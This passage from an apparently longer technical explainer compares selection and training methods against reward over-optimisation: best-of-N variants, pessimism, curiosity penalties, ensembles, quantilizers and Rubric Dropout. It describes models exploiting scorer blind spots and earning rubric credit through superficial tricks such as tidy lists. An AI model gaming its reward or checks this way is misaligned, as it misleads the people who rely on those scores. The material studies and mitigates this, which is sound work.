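1. Collect a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a measure of true quality, for example from a stronger judge.
2. Convert the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1.
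3. Calculate how average true quality changes as the setting increases, and find the point where the change is zero.

For soft best-of-N, that point is where rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers the rule would pick, so favouring high ranks more strongly would not help.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to true quality, except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. When this reversal affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned sharpness chose answers with about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-N did, with about 50 or more candidates. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used them to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.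 Soft selection with the right sharpness reached the peak quality and avoided the decline. When a proxy always conflicted with true quality, the best sharpness was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

HedgeTune searches for a single turning point, but best-of-N can have more than one, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it never does. For example, if quality at rank *u* is *u* − *u*¹⁰⁰ + *u*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the average quality of best-of-N is 0.82 with 10 candidates, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 100,000. Quality that rises and then falls with rank, as in their tests, doesn't cause this problem. Plotting the whole curve for the available candidates, as in the earlier test with a pool of letters, would show any other shape.

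### Pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* examines how well any selection rule can do with only a generator and an imperfect scorer. The answer depends on the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, ε², and on coverage, which measures how often the generator produces good answers. If the target is to do as well as picking uniformly at random from the best 1% of the generator's letters, the coverage coefficient C is 100. A higher C means that good letters are rarer.

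Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than

¼ × √(C × ε²)

compared with the target, for C of at least 16. The reason is that ε² is an average over ordinary letters, so mistakes on rare letters hardly affect it. If all the errors fall on one letter in 100, each of those errors can be ten times ε. The scorer with the blind spot has an ε of only 0.1, although it is completely wrong about the letters it ranks highest.

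Their own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (score − cut-off)/β), and set the cut-off so that the average weight is 1. A smaller β makes the rule more selective.
3. Draw new candidates one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Use the first one accepted.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the cut-off is 0, so the candidates' chances of being selected are 67%, 33% and zero. With β = 0.5, the cut-off rises to 0.75 and the chances become 83%, 17% and zero. Bakshi and Bose's robot planner used weights of the same kind.

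Because the weights grow linearly rather than exponentially, they limit how much a rare mistake can matter. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off isn't negative, no output becomes more than 1/β times as likely as it was before selection. With β = 0.1, a flaw that affects one letter in 1,000 can account for at most 1% of the letters sent, even if the shop writes a million. For the scorer with the blind spot, β = 0.03 gives an average quality of about 0.85 for any large number of letters.

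In plain best-of-N, a larger N makes the candidates more likely to include a good answer but also increases the risk from scoring errors. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3). The pessimistic rule's worst-case loss is proportional to ε, because β limits the risk separately and N determines only the amount of computation. If ε were 1,000 times smaller, the worst-case loss would be 100 times smaller for best-of-N and 1,000 times smaller for the pessimistic rule. Under the pessimistic rule, quality can still decline somewhat as N grows, but not below a floor that depends on β.

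The ideal β is ε/√C, but a shop would know neither ε nor C, so it would have to tune β on checked letters. The guarantee is also weak when coverage is poor, because C is huge if the generator almost never writes a considerate letter.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with several generators and an open-weight reward model. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's levelled off. But two later papers, each with an author from Huang's team, say that in those experiments best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did as well as the pessimistic rule or better.

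### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the pessimistic rule is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. Their rule, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model:

1. Take the internal activations from one layer of the reward model.
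2. Train a small second network to predict these activations on typical answers from the generator. This requires prompts but no human labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction, α. A large α suggests that the candidate is unlike the training answers.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest value of score − λα.

Suppose letter X scores 3.0 with α = 2.5, and letter Y scores 2.4 with α = 0.5. With λ = 0.8, X's score falls to 1.0 and Y's to 2.0, so the shop sends Y.

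The team had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, then tested it there, on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
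| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model's score worked better than using either alone, and accuracy fell little at large N. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better alone. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model chose a correct answer less than 2% of the time with 512 candidates. A penalty can reduce the influence of such a scorer, but it makes more sense to stop using the scorer.

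The penalty may also work partly by favouring the right format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. That answer lacked the final line specified in the prompt, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer in the proper format rose from 976th to first on its question. If the penalty does favour the right format, a program that checked for the final line might have produced some of the same gain.

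Larger versions of the second network predicted the activations with about half the error of the small ones, but accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about 80% instead of about 82%, because the larger versions also predicted the activations for unfamiliar answers well. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network did not improve peak accuracy.

Caution assumes that unfamiliar answers are riskier. If a shop's generator usually writes dull letters, an unusually thoughtful one would also have a high α. And if the generator often writes letters that blame the customer, those letters are familiar and receive no penalty.

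### Combining several reward models

Another way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see whether they agree. Suppose three models give letter X scores of 9, 9 and 3, and give letter Y 6.5 each. There are three common ways to combine them:

| Rule | Letter X | Letter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Minimum | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 6.2 | 6.5 |

Only the mean favours X. The other two rules count disagreement between the models against a candidate. The minimum also lets a single model rule out good letters by wrongly giving them low scores, and the models' scores need a common scale.

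In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They saw no over-optimisation in best-of-N with the minimum or the variance penalty. But quality eventually fell with the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

All three rules depend on the models making different mistakes. If each of three models has its own blind spot covering a random 1% of letters, a letter fools all three only once in a million. If they share the same blind spot, the minimum is wrong about 1% of letters, no better than one model. Averaging has the same limit. When the errors of *k* models have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their mean is

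ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*

times that of one model. With five models and a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 16% of the variance.

Models that share their pretraining tend to share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of scoring models that were each pretrained separately with ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their training on preferences. The separately pretrained ensembles won significantly more comparisons when choosing the best of 64 summaries, but the difference wasn't significant when choosing the best of 32 replies for helpfulness. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles, but no ensemble eliminated it.

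Few organisations can afford to pretrain a language model five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives one shared network several output layers and uses their lowest output as the score. This takes little more compute than one reward model, but the ensemble members share almost all of the network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' result suggests that they also share many errors. For the shop, using reward models from different developers would probably be a cheaper way to get variety than doing several training runs of its own.

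### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler rule for a 2016 workshop. Her "quantilizer" ranks the choices by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it might cause a crash.

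A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of outputs makes each of them ten times as likely as it was under the generator. If one in 10,000 generated plans would cause a crash, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 times, even if those plans have the highest scores. In general, if the quantilizer picks from the top share *q* of outputs, a flaw found in a share *p* of the generator's outputs appears in at most *p*/*q* of the quantilizer's choices.

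A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 14% of outputs spreads its selection more evenly than best-of-18, though both have about the same KL divergence. It can make an output up to seven times as likely, compared with 18 times for best-of-18. With the blind-spot scorer, its average quality is 0.87, the best result of any rule so far.

However, the rule would lower quality for a shop using the noisy scorer, which has no blind spot. With that scorer, the highest-scoring of 256 letters has an average quality of 2.00, while a random choice from the top 14% averages 1.12, less than the highest-scoring of 16. The settings that gave 0.82, 0.85 and 0.87 were also the best possible for one known blind spot, and a shop would have to find its own settings by testing.

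The guarantee is only that a flaw won't become much more common than it was among the generator's ordinary plans, which helps if those plans are mostly harmless. Picking at random from the top 1% of all conceivable plans is not safe in this way, because most of that 1% might be harmful.

### Best-of-Tails

The right amount of selection can differ from one prompt to the next. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it by looking at the highest scores for each prompt:

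1. Draw N candidates and scale their scores to between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N. For each, divide the gap between the next score down (number K + 1) and 1 by the score's own gap to 1, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms, called the Hill estimate, is κ.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ.
4. Pick a candidate with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α−1)), where a smaller λ makes the choice more selective.

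When α is close to 1, the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-N. When α is 2, they increase linearly. For example, with nine scores and κ₀ = 0.1, if the top four scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, κ is 0.79 and α is 1.89. If the top four are 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, κ is 0.04 and α is 1.29, so the rule favours high scores more strongly than in the first case.

Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, meaning that many candidates score close to the maximum. In the earlier discussion of Goodhart's law, the term instead referred to occasional enormous errors.

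The experiments used three generators and four reward models on maths and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, plain and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined. The pessimistic rule stopped improving early, and Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak without a clear decline. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where a reward model was used as the measure of true quality.

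The comparison may be unfair to the pessimistic rule. Hsu and colleagues write the rule without Huang's cut-off, so the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to its score. A candidate scoring 0.9 would then be only 1.5 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.6. If Hsu and colleagues also ran the rule in this form, it is unsurprising that it levelled off early.

A more basic weakness is that the method never measures quality, so many scores near the maximum could mean either that the scorer is unreliable or that the question was easy and most answers are good. In Gui and colleagues' tests, another measure based only on the spread of top scores predicted failures worse than guessing. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, that scores in several clusters can distort it, and that the formula for α is a rule of thumb.

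### Is plain best-of-N suboptimal?

Several of these rules are forms of regularised best-of-N, which maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the generator's distribution. A KL penalty gives the exponential weights of soft best-of-N, and a chi-squared penalty gives Huang's straight-line weights. Another penalty is based on the distance between texts, but Yu and colleagues consider it impractical because it requires comparing every pair of candidates, about 131,000 comparisons for 512 answers.

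Huang and colleagues' proof suggests that the shop needs one of these rules, since plain best-of-N falls short even with the ideal N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal. Adam Block is an author of both papers, and the results don't contradict each other because they define success and scoring error differently:

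| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | The average true quality of the chosen answer | How often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, with a tie counting as half |
| **Scoring error** | The mean squared difference between score and quality | The share of ordinary pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly |
| **Best-of-N with the best N** | Can be suboptimal | Optimal |
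| **Best-of-N with N too large** | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

Win rate and average value can favour opposite selection rules, because win rate counts a disaster as one lost comparison, however large the loss. Suppose an ordinary letter earns the shop between £0 and £1 in goodwill, spread evenly. One rule picks a letter worth £0.95 in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% it picks one that leads to a £1,000 claim. Another rule always picks a letter worth £0.60. The first rule beats an ordinary letter 94% of the time but loses about £9 per letter on average. The second wins only 60% of the time but earns £0.60 per letter.

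Sriraman and Block defend win rate because people usually judge language models by comparing answers, and reward models learn from such comparisons. Nobody observes a letter's "true" score, so an average of true scores may have little meaning. They also point out that doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N selects. These are good reasons to prefer win rate for a chatbot's style, but they are weaker when outcomes involve measurable harm or loss, as with refunds or collisions.

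When answers are simply right or wrong, the selection rule with the highest accuracy also has the highest win rate against the original generator, because a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy always raises the win rate by five points. Sriraman and Block note that Huang's team had already found well-tuned best-of-N to be optimal in this case.

Tuning matters in both papers. Sriraman and Block propose a different penalty to remove the danger of choosing too large an N. It applies mainly to outputs that selection makes more than M times as likely as before. They prove that this version is optimal for win rate and doesn't get worse as N grows, while Huang's rule can be far worse on the same measure. If no output were allowed to become more than M times as likely, the highest average score would come from choosing at random among the top 1/M, which is Taylor's rule.

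Plain best-of-N with a tested N is therefore a reasonable default for the shop. The other rules are most useful when the shop can't test N properly or when the best N varies a lot between messages.

### Penalties when training on a score

Developers who train a generator on a score usually add a KL penalty, so that the reward for an answer becomes

score − β × log(new probability / original probability)

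The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its original probability, averaged over the trained model's answers, is the KL divergence from the original model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. A fully optimised model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Soft best-of-N with a sharpness of 1/β approaches the same distribution as the number of candidates grows.

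The KL penalty limits how far the model moves, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. In the medical rubric experiment, a strong penalty protected the answers mostly by preventing the model from learning, and Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty may not help at all if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty works better alongside other measures. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, taking the minimum of several reward models or penalising their disagreement reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

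### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the score itself during training. At each step, it removes a different random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and scores the model's answers on the rest. All 16 answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison is fair. This is meant to stop a superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well organised", from earning a reward every time.

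The team used two judges to detect over-optimisation. GPT-4o mini provided the training reward. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. In ordinary training on medical questions, the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Stricter grading alone would explain the lower scores, but not why they fell while the other judge's rose.

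The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and "wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected.

| Subject and share of criteria removed | Stronger judge, peak | Stronger judge, late | Wrongly credited, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
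| Medicine, about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. Without dropout, the score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed. In both subjects, the peak of ordinary training was higher than the late average with dropout. A developer with access to the stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak than by adding dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

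Removing between 30% and 50% of the criteria worked best in most runs. In a separate series on medical questions, removing 60% gave slightly worse results late in training than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, removing half did not improve late results in medicine. Keeping all the criteria but giving more weight to those on which answers differed most did worse than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The stronger judge is also a language model.

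Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward tidy lists, removing each independently with a 50% chance removes both only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the reward for lists disappears half the time. This improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Unlike the regrouped medical rubrics, Block Dropout leaves the wording and scoring of the criteria unchanged.

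Dropout depends on repeated training steps, so it is of little use to a shop that only ranks finished letters. If the shop removed random criteria before choosing, each letter's expected total would shrink by the same proportion, and the ranking would only become noisier.
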